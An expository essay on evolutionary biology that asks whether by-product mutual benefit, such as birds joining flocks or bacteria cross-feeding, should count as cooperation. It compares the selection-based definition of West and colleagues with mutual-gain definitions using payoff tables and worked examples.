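# Does by-product mutual benefit count as cooperation?

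## Selfish acts that help others, and why their name is disputed

A small bird is at less risk from hawks when it feeds in a flock than when it feeds alone. If it joins a flock only for its own safety, it also makes the birds already there a little safer, and it gives up nothing extra to do so. Biologists broadly agree about what happens in such a flock but disagree about whether the bird has cooperated.

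The neighbours' gain is a by-product benefit, meaning a benefit that one individual gets from something another does for its own immediate advantage. In a flock, each bird's presence protects the rest, and biologists call this kind of mutual benefit a by-product mutualism. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, give the flock as a simple example and note that its members sometimes belong to different species.

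Suppose that a hawk takes one bird per attack, picks it at random, and attacks large flocks no more often than small ones. In a flock of nine, each bird faces a risk of one in nine, or about 11 per cent, at every attack. If a tenth bird joins, each bird's risk falls to 10 per cent. The newcomer gains far more than the others, because it would otherwise have met the hawk alone, but the other nine gain too. Safety in numbers is only one benefit of real flocks. Connor (1995), in *The Benefits of Mutualism*, also counts better information about predators and food among the by-product benefits of living in a group.

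### Fitness, relatedness and Hamilton's rule

To have "gained" here means to have increased in fitness, which is an individual's success in leaving offspring. Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when their bearers leave more surviving offspring. In *Social semantics*, a paper on the field's vocabulary, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) call the individual that performs a behaviour the actor and the individual it affects the recipient. They count a behaviour as social when it changes the fitness of both.

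They also set two conventions for counting these effects. First, effects are measured over a lifetime. If a newcomer to the flock eats seed that the others might have eaten, and over their lives those birds lose more offspring to hunger than they would have lost to hawks, then the newcomer harmed them, even if they seemed safer that day. Second, effects are absolute. They depend on whether the actor ends up with more surviving offspring than it would otherwise have had, not on whether it does better than the individuals around it.

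Under those conventions, every social behaviour falls into one of four categories, a scheme that goes back to the British biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1964.

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

If the calculation about the hawk holds over a lifetime, joining the flock belongs in the top left box, mutual benefit. The act is then not selfish in Hamilton's technical sense, which requires harm to another individual, though "selfish" in the everyday sense describes the bird's reasons well enough. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from switching between these two senses.

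Altruism puzzled evolutionary theorists because a trait that reduces its bearer's number of offspring should disappear, yet animals do help others to their own detriment. Hamilton's answer was that genes can reach the next generation in two ways. An individual gains direct fitness through its effect on its own production of offspring, and indirect fitness by helping relatives reproduce, since they carry copies of many of the same genes. Relatedness, written *r*, measures how genetically similar the actor and recipient are compared with the population at large. It is zero for two individuals who are no more alike than a random pair, and one half for full siblings in an ordinary outbred population. Hamilton first defined *r* by shared ancestry, but Birch and Okasha (2015) explain that his reasoning also applies where genetic similarity has another source, though family ties remain the most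 common one.

Hamilton's rule puts the two routes together. Selection favours a behaviour when

*rb* > *c*,

where *b* is the recipient's gain in lifetime fitness and *c* is the actor's loss. An act that costs an animal one surviving offspring can spread if it gives a full sibling more than two.

A bird that gains by joining the flock has a negative *c* in this inequality. If the other birds are unrelated to it, *r* is zero, so the left side is zero whatever the value of *b*. The rule is therefore satisfied whether or not the neighbours gain, and their benefit does not explain why the behaviour spread. Among relatives, *b* would add some indirect fitness to an act that already benefits the actor, but kinship should not be assumed. Taborsky, Frommen and Riehl (2016), in *Correlated pay-offs are key to cooperation*, note that even among insects and vertebrates that breed cooperatively, groups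 may consist mainly of non-relatives.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a more precise way to distinguish the flock from cases of real sacrifice. In biology, the "choices" are inherited tendencies and the payoffs are changes in fitness, so the organisms don't have to reason.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game, each of two players either cooperates or defects. According to *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, a game is a prisoner's dilemma only if defecting yields a higher payoff than cooperating whatever the other player does, and mutual cooperation yields a higher payoff than mutual defection. The following payoffs to the player named on the left meet both conditions.

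| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, it earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff whatever the other player does. Two players who follow their own interest both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

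Suppose two pairs of birds nest in the same hedge and a crow comes hunting for eggs. Each pair can chase the crow or stay put. Chasing takes effort but protects the chaser's own nest, and it necessarily protects the other nest too.

| By-product game | Partner acts | Partner abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Player acts** | 5 | 3 |
| **Player abstains** | 4 | 1 |

If the neighbours chase the crow, joining in yields 5 and doing nothing yields 4. If they don't, chasing alone yields 3 and doing nothing yields 1. Chasing is therefore the better choice whatever the neighbours do. It also helps them either way, raising their payoff from 3 to 5 if they chase and from 1 to 4 if they don't.

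In both games, a player that cooperates always raises its partner's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner's payoff rises from 0 to 3 or from 1 to 5. The games differ only in how cooperating affects the cooperator, who loses 1 or 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and gains 1 or 2 in the by-product game.

Over generations the two games have opposite outcomes. Suppose individuals in a large population meet at random and a share *p* of them cooperate or, in the second game, act. In the prisoner's dilemma cooperators earn 3*p* on average and defectors earn 1 + 4*p*. Defectors are ahead by 1 + *p* however common cooperation is, so cooperation dies out. In the by-product game those who act earn 3 + 2*p* and those who abstain earn 1 + 3*p*. The advantage of acting is 2 − *p*, which never falls below 1, so acting spreads until everyone does it. This requires no kinship, memory or punishment. *The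 Limits of Our Explanation*, a study of cooperation in a social bacterium, draws the usual conclusion that an action does not require explanation if it straightforwardly benefits the individual performing it, because selection would favour it anyway.

When a bird that chases is paired with one that sits tight, the idler gets 4 and the chaser gets 3. The idler does better than its partner, but it would have had 5 if it had joined in. In a large population it competes with everyone, including all the pairs in which both birds chase, which is why the convention about absolute effects matters. The idler's advantage over its partner also explains why some theorists class the by-product game as a social dilemma. *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, a mathematical paper on how behaviour spreads, defines a social dilemma by three requirements: two cooperators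 do better than two defectors, a cooperator is always the better partner to have, and in a mixed pair the defector does better than the cooperator. Four rankings of the payoffs satisfy all three, including the prisoner's dilemma and by-product mutualism, although the paper adds that by-product mutualism involves no actual dilemma.

Telling the two games apart is harder in nature than on paper, because the payoffs an observer can see are not always the payoffs in fitness. *Helping in humans and other animals* makes this point about individuals who depend on each other. Suppose each player's fitness equals its own payoff plus a fraction *s* of its partner's. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 + 3*s*, and defecting against one is still worth 5, since the partner gets nothing. Cooperating with a defector is worth 5*s*, and mutual defection is worth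 1 + *s*. Once *s* passes one quarter, a player does better by cooperating with a defector, and once *s* passes two thirds, it does better by cooperating with anyone. Cooperation that looks like a sacrifice then serves the actor's own interest, and the article calls the resulting game a "prisoner's delight". So an observer who sees one animal hand food to another can't tell from that alone which game they are playing.

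### Where the name came from

In 1975, Mary Jane West-Eberhard, a biologist known for her work on social wasps, described mutualism maintained by "ordinary selfish behaviour incidentally benefiting neighbours". Jerram Brown, who studied birds that breed in groups, called it by-product mutualism in 1983. Both attributions come from Connor.

According to Connor, two other theories dominated thinking about help between members of the same species through the 1970s, and both concerned help that requires a sacrifice from the helper. One was Hamilton's. The other was reciprocal altruism, which Robert Trivers proposed in 1971. It holds that an individual can benefit from helping a stranger if the stranger is likely to return the favour later. Trivers compared the payoffs of helping and not helping over repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game that psychologists were already using in experiments.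 In 1981 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, and Hamilton reported two computer tournaments in which strategies played the repeated game against one another. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, won both.

Axelrod and Hamilton's paper did more than any other to make the prisoner's dilemma the standard model of cooperation in biology, and researchers still cite it heavily. It mentioned a striking range of species but offered no specific evidence that any of them played the game. Leimar and McNamara attribute its influence more to what it alluded to than to what it demonstrated. They add that even Trivers's animal examples, cleaner fish and alarm calls, were not reciprocity in the strict sense. Those cases look more like pseudo-reciprocity, in which an individual invests in a partner to receive more of the by-product benefits that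 the partner provides.

Connor classes mixed flocks, fish schools and herds as by-product mutualism. He also includes cormorants that drive fish together and a group of five killer whales that swam in formation at an ice floe, making a wave that washed a seal into the water. He excludes accidental benefits, such as those between two plants that happen to grow side by side, one leaking nutrients and the other bearing thorns. At least one party must have a trait that appears adapted to getting benefits from the other, even if it is only a tendency to approach. Flocks qualify because birds seek them out, but this attraction brings safety to the bird that joins and need not have evolved to provide safety to others.

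The success of the prisoner's dilemma also changed how theorists use the word "cooperate". In that game it is the label for a move that leaves the player worse off than the alternative would. Theorists kept the label for games in which the same move is the player's best option, so the literature describes by-product mutualism as a game where everyone "cooperates". Field biologists often use the word the same way. Mesterton-Gibbons, describing his work with Lee Dugatkin on cooperation among animals, lists by-product mutualism as one of four categories of cooperative behaviour, alongside kin-selected behaviour, group-selected behaviour and reciprocal altruism. To readers who took the word from Hamilton's problem of why anyone would help others at their own expense, this sounds like describing a self-interested act as a sacrifice.

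Replacing the word "cooperation" settles little, because the alternatives are disputed too. West and colleagues would keep "mutualism" for cooperation between species, as ecologists generally do, and they propose "mutual benefit" for any behaviour that raises the fitness of both actor and recipient. Taborsky (2007) replies that a benefit is not a behaviour, and that "mutualism" is the correct term within a species too. This disagreement is about the label for one box in Hamilton's table, and they could settle it by agreement without learning anything new about animals. The dispute over "cooperation" is more substantive, because it is about whether the word should describe an act's results or the reason selection favoured it.

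On one view, cooperation is behaviour that benefits a recipient and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. A bird that joins a flock only for its own safety has therefore not cooperated. On the other view, cooperation depends on who gains, so the bird has cooperated because it and its neighbours all benefit.

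## The view that cooperation must be selected for its benefit to others

West and colleagues defend the first of these two views. They define cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species*, a review, describes this definition as one of many. It also gives another, in which individuals cooperate when they act, at the same time or in turn, to achieve a shared goal.

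### What each part of the definition requires

"Behaviour" here implies no purpose on the actor's part. Seventeen years later, West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, repeat the definition almost unchanged, including the qualification about partial reasons, but refer to a "trait or behaviour". A molecule that a bacterium secretes can therefore count as cooperation as readily as a bird's attack on a crow.

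The definition requires that the recipient benefit but leaves open what happens to the actor, so it covers all altruism and some mutual benefit. West and colleagues had a practical reason for leaving this open. In many birds and mammals, some adults help to raise young that are not their own, which biologists call cooperative breeding. Much of the research on these species tries to measure how much the helpers gain through their own reproduction and how much through that of relatives. Some authors use "cooperation" only for behaviour that raises the actor's own fitness as well as the recipient's. On that usage, calling these animals cooperative breeders would assume that helping raises the helper's own fitness before anyone had measured whether it does.

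The requirement that selection favour the behaviour *because of* the benefit to others is a causal claim, and it largely determines which behaviours count as cooperation. Hamilton's rule shows how a relative's gain can influence selection on a behaviour. An unrelated recipient's gain can also do so if it brings the actor some benefit in return, as when a neighbour that survives the winter helps drive off predators in the spring. When a bird joins a flock of strangers only for its own safety, their gain influences selection in neither way.

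The words "at least partially" matter when only some of a behaviour's advantage to the actor depends on its benefit to others. A bird in the shared hedge already benefits from chasing the crow. But suppose that neighbours who lose their eggs abandon the hedge, and that neighbours who stay help to chase crows the following year. Chasing then has a further advantage that depends on the neighbours' having benefited, so West and colleagues would count it as cooperation. They set no minimum share, so a behaviour would still qualify if nine tenths of its advantage came from serving the actor's immediate interest.

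Small changes in a definition's wording can remove this requirement. *Exploring cooperation among social pathogens*, a review of disease-causing microbes, cites West's work for a definition of cooperation as behaviour that raises the fitness of those involved and evolves because of the advantages it confers. That wording doesn't specify who must receive the advantages, so it would include joining a flock, which only the phrase about the effect *on the recipient* excludes.

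### Elephants, dung beetles and bacteria

Several biologists had used a simpler definition of "cooperation", as any behaviour that benefits a recipient, whether or not the actor gains. West and colleagues think this is too broad, and they give the example of an elephant producing dung. The elephant benefits by getting rid of waste and dung beetles benefit by using the dung, so under the simpler definition, the elephant is cooperating with the beetles.

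It seems absurd to say that an elephant cooperates with dung beetles by producing dung, even though both animals gain. According to West and Griffin, this is because the benefit to the beetles does not explain why elephants evolved to produce dung. Selection would still favour elephants that emptied their bowels if every dung beetle died out.

The elephant dung example is a good objection to the idea that any benefit to a recipient is enough for cooperation. It is weaker against the idea that cooperation requires mutual help, because the beetles need not do anything for the elephant, so defenders of a mutual-gain definition can exclude the case. West and colleagues describe the dung as a one-way by-product benefit.

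Their next example removes this weakness. Two species of bacteria live side by side, and each feeds on a waste product of the other, which microbiologists call cross-feeding. Here both species benefit, so the case belongs in the mutual-benefit box of Hamilton's table. West and colleagues still deny that it is cooperation, because each species has to get rid of its waste and would do so even if nothing nearby could eat it.

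They would call the exchange cooperation if species A evolved to release more of its waste because the extra feeds species B, which then releases more of the waste that A eats. The two species may still exchange the same substances as before, so an observer might notice only a difference in quantity.

In a hypothetical case, a mutant of species A releases more of species B's food than it needs to, which lowers its fitness by 1 unit. B grows faster on the extra food and leaks more of its own waste, which raises the mutant's fitness by 2 units. The mutant gains 1 unit overall, so the mutation spreads. If the extra food did nothing for B, the mutant would lose 1 unit and gain nothing, and the mutation would disappear. B's benefit is therefore part of the reason A releases so much, whereas it played no part when A was only discharging waste.

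The mutants must also receive more of the return than ordinary A cells do. In well-stirred liquid, ordinary A cells receive as much of B's extra waste as the mutants, without giving anything up for it, so they outgrow the mutants. Cells that benefit without contributing are cheats, and West and Griffin regard them as the central difficulty in explaining cooperation among bacteria. Ordinary cross-feeding does not have this problem, because a cell that stopped discharging its waste would save nothing and might poison itself.

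West and colleagues also don't address whether A and B both cooperate in the altered case. They call the interaction cooperation, but their definition applies to behaviours, and only A's behaviour has changed in the required way. B releases more waste simply because it is growing faster. Strictly, then, only A cooperates. Hesse and O'Brien (2024), in *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities*, call a mutualism cooperative only if each species releases more than its own growth requires and selection favours the excess in each because it benefits the other.

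In practice, it may be very hard to tell the kinds of cross-feeding apart. West and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult to decide whether some mutually beneficial behaviours are cooperation, and they take this as a sign that the question is important. Hesse and O'Brien point out that researchers running laboratory tests need strains that don't engage in the behaviour to compare with those that do, and natural communities may not contain any.

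### Reasons for drawing the line there

West and colleagues defend their definition partly by analogy with research on animal communication, which distinguishes signals from cues. They take the distinction from John Maynard Smith and David Harper's 2003 book *Animal Signals*. A signal is an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of that effect, and that works because the receiver's response has also evolved. A cue is any feature of the world that an animal can use to guide what it does next. A male frog's call is a signal to females. The carbon dioxide in a sleeping person's breath is a cue to a mosquito, because people did not evolve to breathe out for the mosquito's benefit.

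Breath and dung are both useful to other animals, but neither is produced for that reason. West and colleagues report that distinguishing signals from cues has made a clear general account of communication possible, and they expect a similar distinction to help in the study of cooperation.

The analogy with signals is good evidence that sorting traits by the selection that maintains them can be useful. It is weaker evidence about what to call the resulting categories, since biologists could draw the same distinction between "selected cooperation" and "by-product cooperation" without losing anything. The analogy is also imperfect, because a signal requires that the receiver's response has evolved, whereas a recipient of cooperation need not have evolved any response to the help. West and colleagues also acknowledge, crediting the biologist Alan Grafen, that the definition of a signal doesn't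 exclude acts that work through their practical effects and carry no information, so it might even include reciprocal help.

A more direct argument starts from Hamilton's problem of why anyone would help others to their own detriment. If that problem is what makes cooperation interesting, it makes sense to use the word for behaviour whose evolution cannot be explained without the benefit to others.

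Many bacteria, for example, secrete siderophores, molecules that capture iron from the surroundings. Neighbouring cells can take up the iron too, so a cell that makes no siderophores saves resources and still gets iron. West and Griffin expect such cheats to increase in a well-mixed population, the simplest case. Explaining why siderophores persist therefore depends on who receives the iron. The usual explanation is that bacteria grow in clusters of genetically identical cells, so the benefit goes to copies of the same genes. By contrast, we can explain why elephants produce dung without considering which other animals benefit from it.

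West and Griffin concede that nobody has to call siderophores cooperation. But they think doing so has large advantages, because a shared term connects work on bacteria with a much larger literature on animals and lets researchers test hypotheses from one field in the other. They cite the importance of kin selection "from bacteria to birds" as a success of this approach. Including waste disposal in the category would make it harder to tell where such hypotheses apply, since relatedness does not affect whether elephants defecate.

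By-product mutualisms often need a social explanation too, which weakens this argument. A bird joins a flock because the other birds share the risk, so any explanation of the habit has to mention them. But it can leave out the benefit they receive. The argument therefore supports West and colleagues' definition only if the puzzle about cooperation is specifically why animals benefit others. Someone who finds it equally puzzling that animals live and hunt together at all has less reason to accept the restriction.

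Hesse and O'Brien add that careless use of the word "cooperation" has created false puzzles in microbiology. Microbes depend heavily on one another. Only 40 to 65 per cent of the species in the human gut make B vitamins, for instance, and the rest rely on vitamins that other species produce. Microbiologists often call an interaction cooperative when the presence of one species helps another to grow. A biologist who reads "cooperative" in the sense of Hamilton's problem will then ask why a microbe would help an unrelated species to its own detriment, and how that behaviour could persist. Kinship can't explain help between species, so the biologist looks for reciprocity or enforcement.

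Hesse and O'Brien argue that in many of these cases no microbe has been generous. They draw on the Black Queen hypothesis, which J. Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser proposed in 2012 and named after the queen of spades, the card that players try to avoid in Hearts. In this hypothesis, a cell makes a product for its own use, but some of it leaks out and neighbouring cells absorb it. If a neighbour then loses the gene for making the product, it saves the resources it would have spent and uses what leaks from other cells. Such mutants multiply while they are rare. As they become common, the leaked supply runs short and the cells that still make their own regain the advantage, so the two types can coexist.

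The dependence arose from a mutation in the cell that receives the product. The cell that supplies it is doing what it did before, though the result looks like one microbe providing for another. Hesse and O'Brien describe the supplier as stuck in the role of helper. Its behaviour requires no special explanation, because the supplier needs the product too.

On this view, not every leaked substance is a by-product. Secreting siderophores probably counts as cooperation among cells of one species, because selection favours it partly for the iron it brings to close relatives. The same molecules may also supply iron to a different species nearby, but that benefit is incidental. A single secretion can therefore be cooperation towards one recipient and a by-product benefit to another, so applying the definition to a trait requires specifying the recipient.

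Hesse and O'Brien make a strong case against calling something cooperation because both parties gain and then reasoning as if one of them had made a sacrifice. This mistake comes from switching between two meanings of "cooperation". A microbiologist who consistently uses the word to mean only that both species benefit will not look for an explanation of generosity. The risk of confusion is a reason to settle on one meaning, and it favours West and colleagues' meaning mainly because so much existing theory about cooperation already assumes that help needs explaining.

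### Help identified by its design

Hesse and O'Brien also say that a cooperative trait must be costly to produce, which West and colleagues' definition does not require. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1996) had already argued that cost is the wrong thing to look for, though they were writing about altruism. In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, they point out that a gazelle walking towards a hidden lion fits the biological definition of altruism exactly, because the gazelle loses its life and the lion gains a meal, yet nobody thinks that gazelles have evolved to feed lions.

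Tooby and Cosmides suspect that biologists insisted on a cost to the helper in order to exclude incidental benefits, and the gazelle example shows that this test fails. They ask instead whether the organism has machinery that is well designed to benefit others. By "design" they mean organisation produced by natural selection, and they follow the biologist George Williams in treating features such as efficiency, precision, reliability and specialisation as evidence of it. An eye, for example, has a lens, an adjustable opening and muscles that coordinate it with the other eye, and these parts would be extremely unlikely to fit together so well if selection had not favoured seeing. Tooby and Cosmides want to apply the same reasoning to help. If an animal has complex machinery that reliably benefits others, that machinery needs an explanation whether helping harms the helper, benefits it or has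 no effect on it.

This separates two questions that the word "altruism" tends to join: whether a trait exists in order to help, and whether helping harms the helper. West and colleagues' definition also separates them, since it lets an actor gain from cooperating. The two proposals call for different evidence. Tooby and Cosmides look for elaborate structure shaped over many generations, which researchers can study in a living animal. But simple traits may have very little such structure. A bacterium that evolves to release somewhat more waste could satisfy West and colleagues' definition without any machinery recognisably designed for giving.

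Tooby and Cosmides also describe how such machinery might begin with by-products. As animals go about their business, they constantly benefit and harm others without any effect on themselves. Suppose one person knows the way back to camp and another is lost. The first person loses almost nothing by letting the other follow. If several routes or departure times suit her about equally well, a small reward from the lost person could be enough to make her choose the one that helps. Selection can then favour individuals who reward useful behaviour, and in turn those who adjust their behaviour to earn the reward.

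This route avoids a problem that tit-for-tat faces when it is rare, which is that a lone reciprocator among defectors makes a sacrifice to help each new partner and gets nothing back. A lone individual who rewards others for benefits they already provide doesn't have to make the first sacrifice. As in the cross-feeding bacteria, a benefit that was at first incidental begins to influence what the actor does.

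McCullough and Pedersen (2013), in *The Evolution of Generosity*, combine the biological and psychological versions of this view. They use the term "benefit-delivery devices" for biological systems that evolved at least partly because of the benefits they caused organisms to deliver to others. They repeat the elephant example and reuse the walk back to camp, this time to warn about cases that they think people often mistake for generosity. A woman who walks home while a lost companion follows is pursuing her own interest, and the companion is taking advantage of it. McCullough and Pedersen set such cases aside before discussing how generosity evolved. This is consistent with Tooby and Cosmides, who treat the unrewarded walk as only the starting point.

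### By-product benefits in the 2007 paper's own examples

West and colleagues do not always separate by-product benefits from cooperation as sharply as their definition suggests. They list a shared interest as one of the ways cooperation can raise the actor's own fitness. Their example is that in some cooperatively breeding species, everyone in a large group survives better or finds more food, so an individual can gain by helping to rear unrelated young that will enlarge the group.

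The helper's eventual gain may well be a by-product of the young animals' presence, since they need not do anything for the helper's sake. The help still fits the definition, because the helper gains only if the young survive, and their survival is the benefit that the help gave them. A by-product can make cooperation worthwhile for the actor, provided that the by-product results from the recipient's gain.

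Another of their examples, a small model, is harder to reconcile. It is meant to show that some behaviour other authors had called "weakly altruistic" is really in the actor's own interest. Each member of a pair can spend resources to produce a benefit worth three times the cost, and the two share the benefit equally. If everyone starts with a fitness of 10 and contributing costs 2, the individual named on the left ends up with the fitness shown.

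| Shared benefit | Partner contributes | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual contributes** | 14 | 11 |
| **Individual does not** | 13 | 10 |

A contributor gives up 2 and gets back 3 as its own share, so it gains 1 whatever its partner does. The payoffs rank in the same order as those of the birds chasing the crow, and the model is a by-product game.

West and colleagues nevertheless call the contributors "cooperators" and their behaviour "cooperative behaviour". Their conclusion that contributing need not be altruistic holds whatever the behaviour is called, and they note that traits of this kind can also benefit relatives. But if the partners are unrelated and the contributor gets nothing back from the partner's gain, their own definition implies that contributing is not cooperation.

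## The view that mutual gain is enough

Many biologists would say that the contributors in that model cooperate, even if their partners are strangers who never repay them. These biologists define cooperation by who gains from it, so a contribution that benefits both partners counts, regardless of why selection favoured it.

Definitions of cooperation differ on whose gain counts. Sachs and colleagues (2004), in *The evolution of cooperation*, include any behaviour that benefits a recipient. Bergmüller, Johnstone and colleagues (2007), in *Integrating cooperative breeding into theoretical concepts of cooperation*, require everyone involved to gain. Lee Dugatkin, in his 1997 book *Cooperation among Animals*, defines cooperation as a good result that a group can reach only by acting together. An elephant whose dung feeds beetles cooperates with them under Sachs and colleagues' definition, but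 the two stricter definitions can exclude it.

### Three routes to cooperation

Sachs and colleagues begin with Darwin's point that natural selection cannot favour a trait in one species solely for the good of another. Yet cooperation is common within and between species. Their definition of cooperation doesn't specify a cause, so they can ask which causes produce it. They sort these causes into three routes, each with subdivisions.

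One route is called directed reciprocation, which means cooperating with individuals who give something in return. It can work through partner choice, in which an individual gives more to partners that treat it well. Bean plants, for example, house bacteria called rhizobia in their roots, which convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. A plant chooses among partners when it supplies productive bacteria better than idle ones. Directed reciprocation can also work through partner-fidelity feedback, in which two partners stay together so long that helping the other benefits the helper. For example, bacteria that live inside an insect and pass only from mother to offspring benefit from helping their host, because they leave no descendants if it dies before breeding.

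Kin selection works through shared genes and takes two forms. In kin choice, animals recognise relatives and help them in preference to strangers, as when a bird whose own nest has failed feeds a brother's chicks. Kin fidelity doesn't require recognition. If individuals stay close to where they were born, as bacteria do in a growing colony, most of their neighbours are relatives, so help given to whoever is nearby mostly goes to kin.

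The remaining route is by-product benefits, where cooperation is an incidental consequence of selfish action. The benefit can run one way, as from an elephant to a beetle, or both ways, as between two bacteria that eat each other's waste. In by-product reciprocity, an individual makes an effort in order to receive more of a by-product. Other authors call this pseudo-reciprocity. Bergmüller and colleagues give the example of ants that tend a fungus. The fungus grows for its own benefit, and the ants help it grow and later harvest some of it.

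In this scheme, self-interest is one explanation of cooperation, alongside kinship and repayment. West and colleagues would not count one-way or two-way by-products as cooperation, but they could count the ants' gardening, because selection favours it only if it makes the fungus grow better.

Sachs and colleagues say that natural systems of cooperation often involve more than one of these routes. But Bergmüller and colleagues think that reviews have been too quick to explain all of cooperative breeding by a single mechanism, and they cite Sachs and colleagues' use of by-product benefits as an example. A helper might gain from living in a larger group in several ways. It might defend the territory to protect itself, which protects its neighbours as a by-product. It might also feed unrelated chicks, either because a larger group is safer or because the chicks will later help to raise its own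 young, but neither kind of feeding provides a by-product benefit.

### Acting cooperatively and achieving cooperation

Bergmüller and colleagues define cooperation as an interaction that produces net benefits for all the individuals involved. They call an interaction parasitism if one individual gains and the others lose, and competition if everyone loses. In *Cooperation and deception*, Brosnan and Bshary (2010) similarly define cooperation as an interaction that increases each partner's direct fitness on average.

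Both papers distinguish cooperation from cooperative behaviour, which a single individual performs. Bergmüller and colleagues count an act as cooperative behaviour if it increases another individual's fitness, whatever its effect on the actor's own fitness.

An animal can therefore behave cooperatively in a relationship that is not cooperation. Suppose a young bird stays on its parents' territory and brings enough food to the nest for them to raise one extra chick. It also eats food that would have supported two more. Each delivery is cooperative behaviour, but the parents would do better if the helper left, so the relationship as a whole is parasitism. Bergmüller and colleagues think that some cooperative breeding may be like this.

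Bshary and Bergmüller (2008), in *Distinguishing four fundamental approaches to the evolution of helping*, note that most people have at some time done a favour in the hope of a return that never came. They behaved cooperatively, but no cooperation took place. A cooperative strategy may also produce little cooperative behaviour, because a tit-for-tat player that meets a constant defector cooperates only in the first round.

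Dugatkin had made the same distinction ten years earlier. He pointed out that "to cooperate" can mean to achieve cooperation, which a group does, or to behave in a way that makes cooperation possible, which an individual can do even if the others don't. In *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, Requejo-Martínez (2013) uses this distinction to argue that West and colleagues are wrong to define cooperation as something one individual does, because it takes at least two.

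That is a fair complaint about their wording, and it helps explain why they called an exchange between two bacteria cooperation when only one had evolved to give more. But it doesn't affect their main claim. They could call their category "cooperative behaviour" and still insist that selection must favour the behaviour partly for its benefit to the recipient.

Taborsky (2007), in *Cooperation built the Tower of Babel*, objects that it is confusing if a "cooperative interaction" must benefit everyone when a "cooperative action" need only benefit someone else. He imagines a three-year-old helping a parent with the dishes. Her help probably doesn't raise anybody's fitness, so it is neither cooperation nor cooperative behaviour in Bergmüller and colleagues' sense, although any parent would call it cooperation.

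Requiring everyone to gain also excludes much of the help that first made cooperation a puzzle. Sterile worker insects often die defending the queen's offspring. This behavior can spread through the relatives they protect, but Brosnan and Bshary define cooperation by direct fitness alone, and a worker that dies loses whatever direct fitness it had. Bshary and Bergmüller would call the behavior altruism. The all-parties definition is therefore broader than West and colleagues' definition in including flocks of self-interested birds, but narrower in excluding a bee that dies for its sisters.

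### What the elephant gains from the beetles

Whether the elephant and the beetles both gain depends on what their situation is compared with. Bergmüller and colleagues stress that the size of a cost or benefit is always relative to some alternative. A jackal may do better hunting with one partner than hunting alone, but worse than it would have done with another partner.

An elephant and the beetles that use its dung both gain if we compare the elephant's defecating with its never defecating. If we instead compare it with defecating where there are no beetles, only the beetles gain, because the elephant is no better off for having met them. A definition of cooperation as an interaction that benefits everyone calls for the second comparison, so it excludes the elephant without any reference to selection.

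Brosnan and Bshary nevertheless concede this case to West and colleagues. They call the requirement about selection an important addition because it excludes defecating elephants, which would otherwise fit the definition of cooperation. The concession makes sense if they are judging the act of defecating, which benefits both animals. But their own definition concerns what partners gain from an interaction, and the elephant gains nothing from interacting with the other animal.

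The exclusion still depends on what beetles do for elephants, and similar cases can turn out differently. Requejo-Martínez notes that elephant calves eat other elephants' dung to acquire the gut bacteria they need to digest local plants. He then supposes that more dung produces more of these bacteria, which in turn enable elephants to produce more dung. Elephants and bacteria would then each gain from the other, so the all-parties definition would count this as cooperation, even though elephants might defecate for exactly the same reason as before.

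Two kinds of bacteria that live on each other's waste are a simpler case of the same problem. Each grows better when the other is present, which counts as cooperation on the all-parties view but not for West and colleagues. Bergmüller and colleagues would instead call the exchange mutualism if the bacteria belonged to different species, since they follow a tradition of reserving "cooperation" for members of one species. That is only a difference of label, and it disappears if the bacteria are two strains of the same species.

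The definitions give the following verdicts, counting only direct fitness as gain in the middle column.

| Is it cooperation? | If a recipient must gain | If every party must gain | If selection must favour it for the recipient's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant feeding dung beetles | Yes | No | No |
| Two strains living on each other's waste | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sterile worker dying for its colony | Yes | No | Yes |

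### Results that no individual can reach alone

Dugatkin, as quoted by Requejo-Martínez, defines cooperation as an outcome that is good "in some appropriate sense" for the members of a group and that also requires collective action. An individual may still end up worse off relative to the others. An elephant can produce dung on its own, so by this definition it isn't cooperating with the beetles either.

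*Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which a group of lionesses can kill a deer that a single lioness could not have separated from its herd. The birds that chase a crow from a shared hedge are harder to classify. One pair can partly protect both nests, and two pairs can protect them better, so whether the birds are cooperating depends on whether collective action must be necessary for any success or only for the full benefit.

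The lionesses also differ from the birds in a way that matters to the dispute. In the by-product game, a bird did better by chasing the crow whatever its neighbours did, but a lioness that sets out after a large animal may get nothing if the others stay behind. Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt. Two hunters can each pursue a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or hunt rabbits, which each can catch alone. The following payoffs to the player named on the left fit this game.

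| Stag hunt | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts stag** | 5 | 0 |
| **Player hunts rabbits** | 3 | 2 |

A rabbit hunter earns slightly more when the partner hunts stags, because the rabbit hunter keeps all the rabbits. If a share *p* of a large population hunts stags and individuals meet at random, stag hunters earn 5*p* on average and rabbit hunters earn 2 + *p*. These are equal when *p* is one half. If more than half the population hunts stags, stag hunting spreads to everyone. If fewer do, it dies out, even though everyone would be better off hunting stags together.

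*Institutionalised Commitment* argues that cooperation needs an explanation even when it benefits both sides, and the stag hunt shows one reason why. When stag hunters are rare, they do badly because they seldom find partners, so something other than mutual gain has to bring the first ones together.

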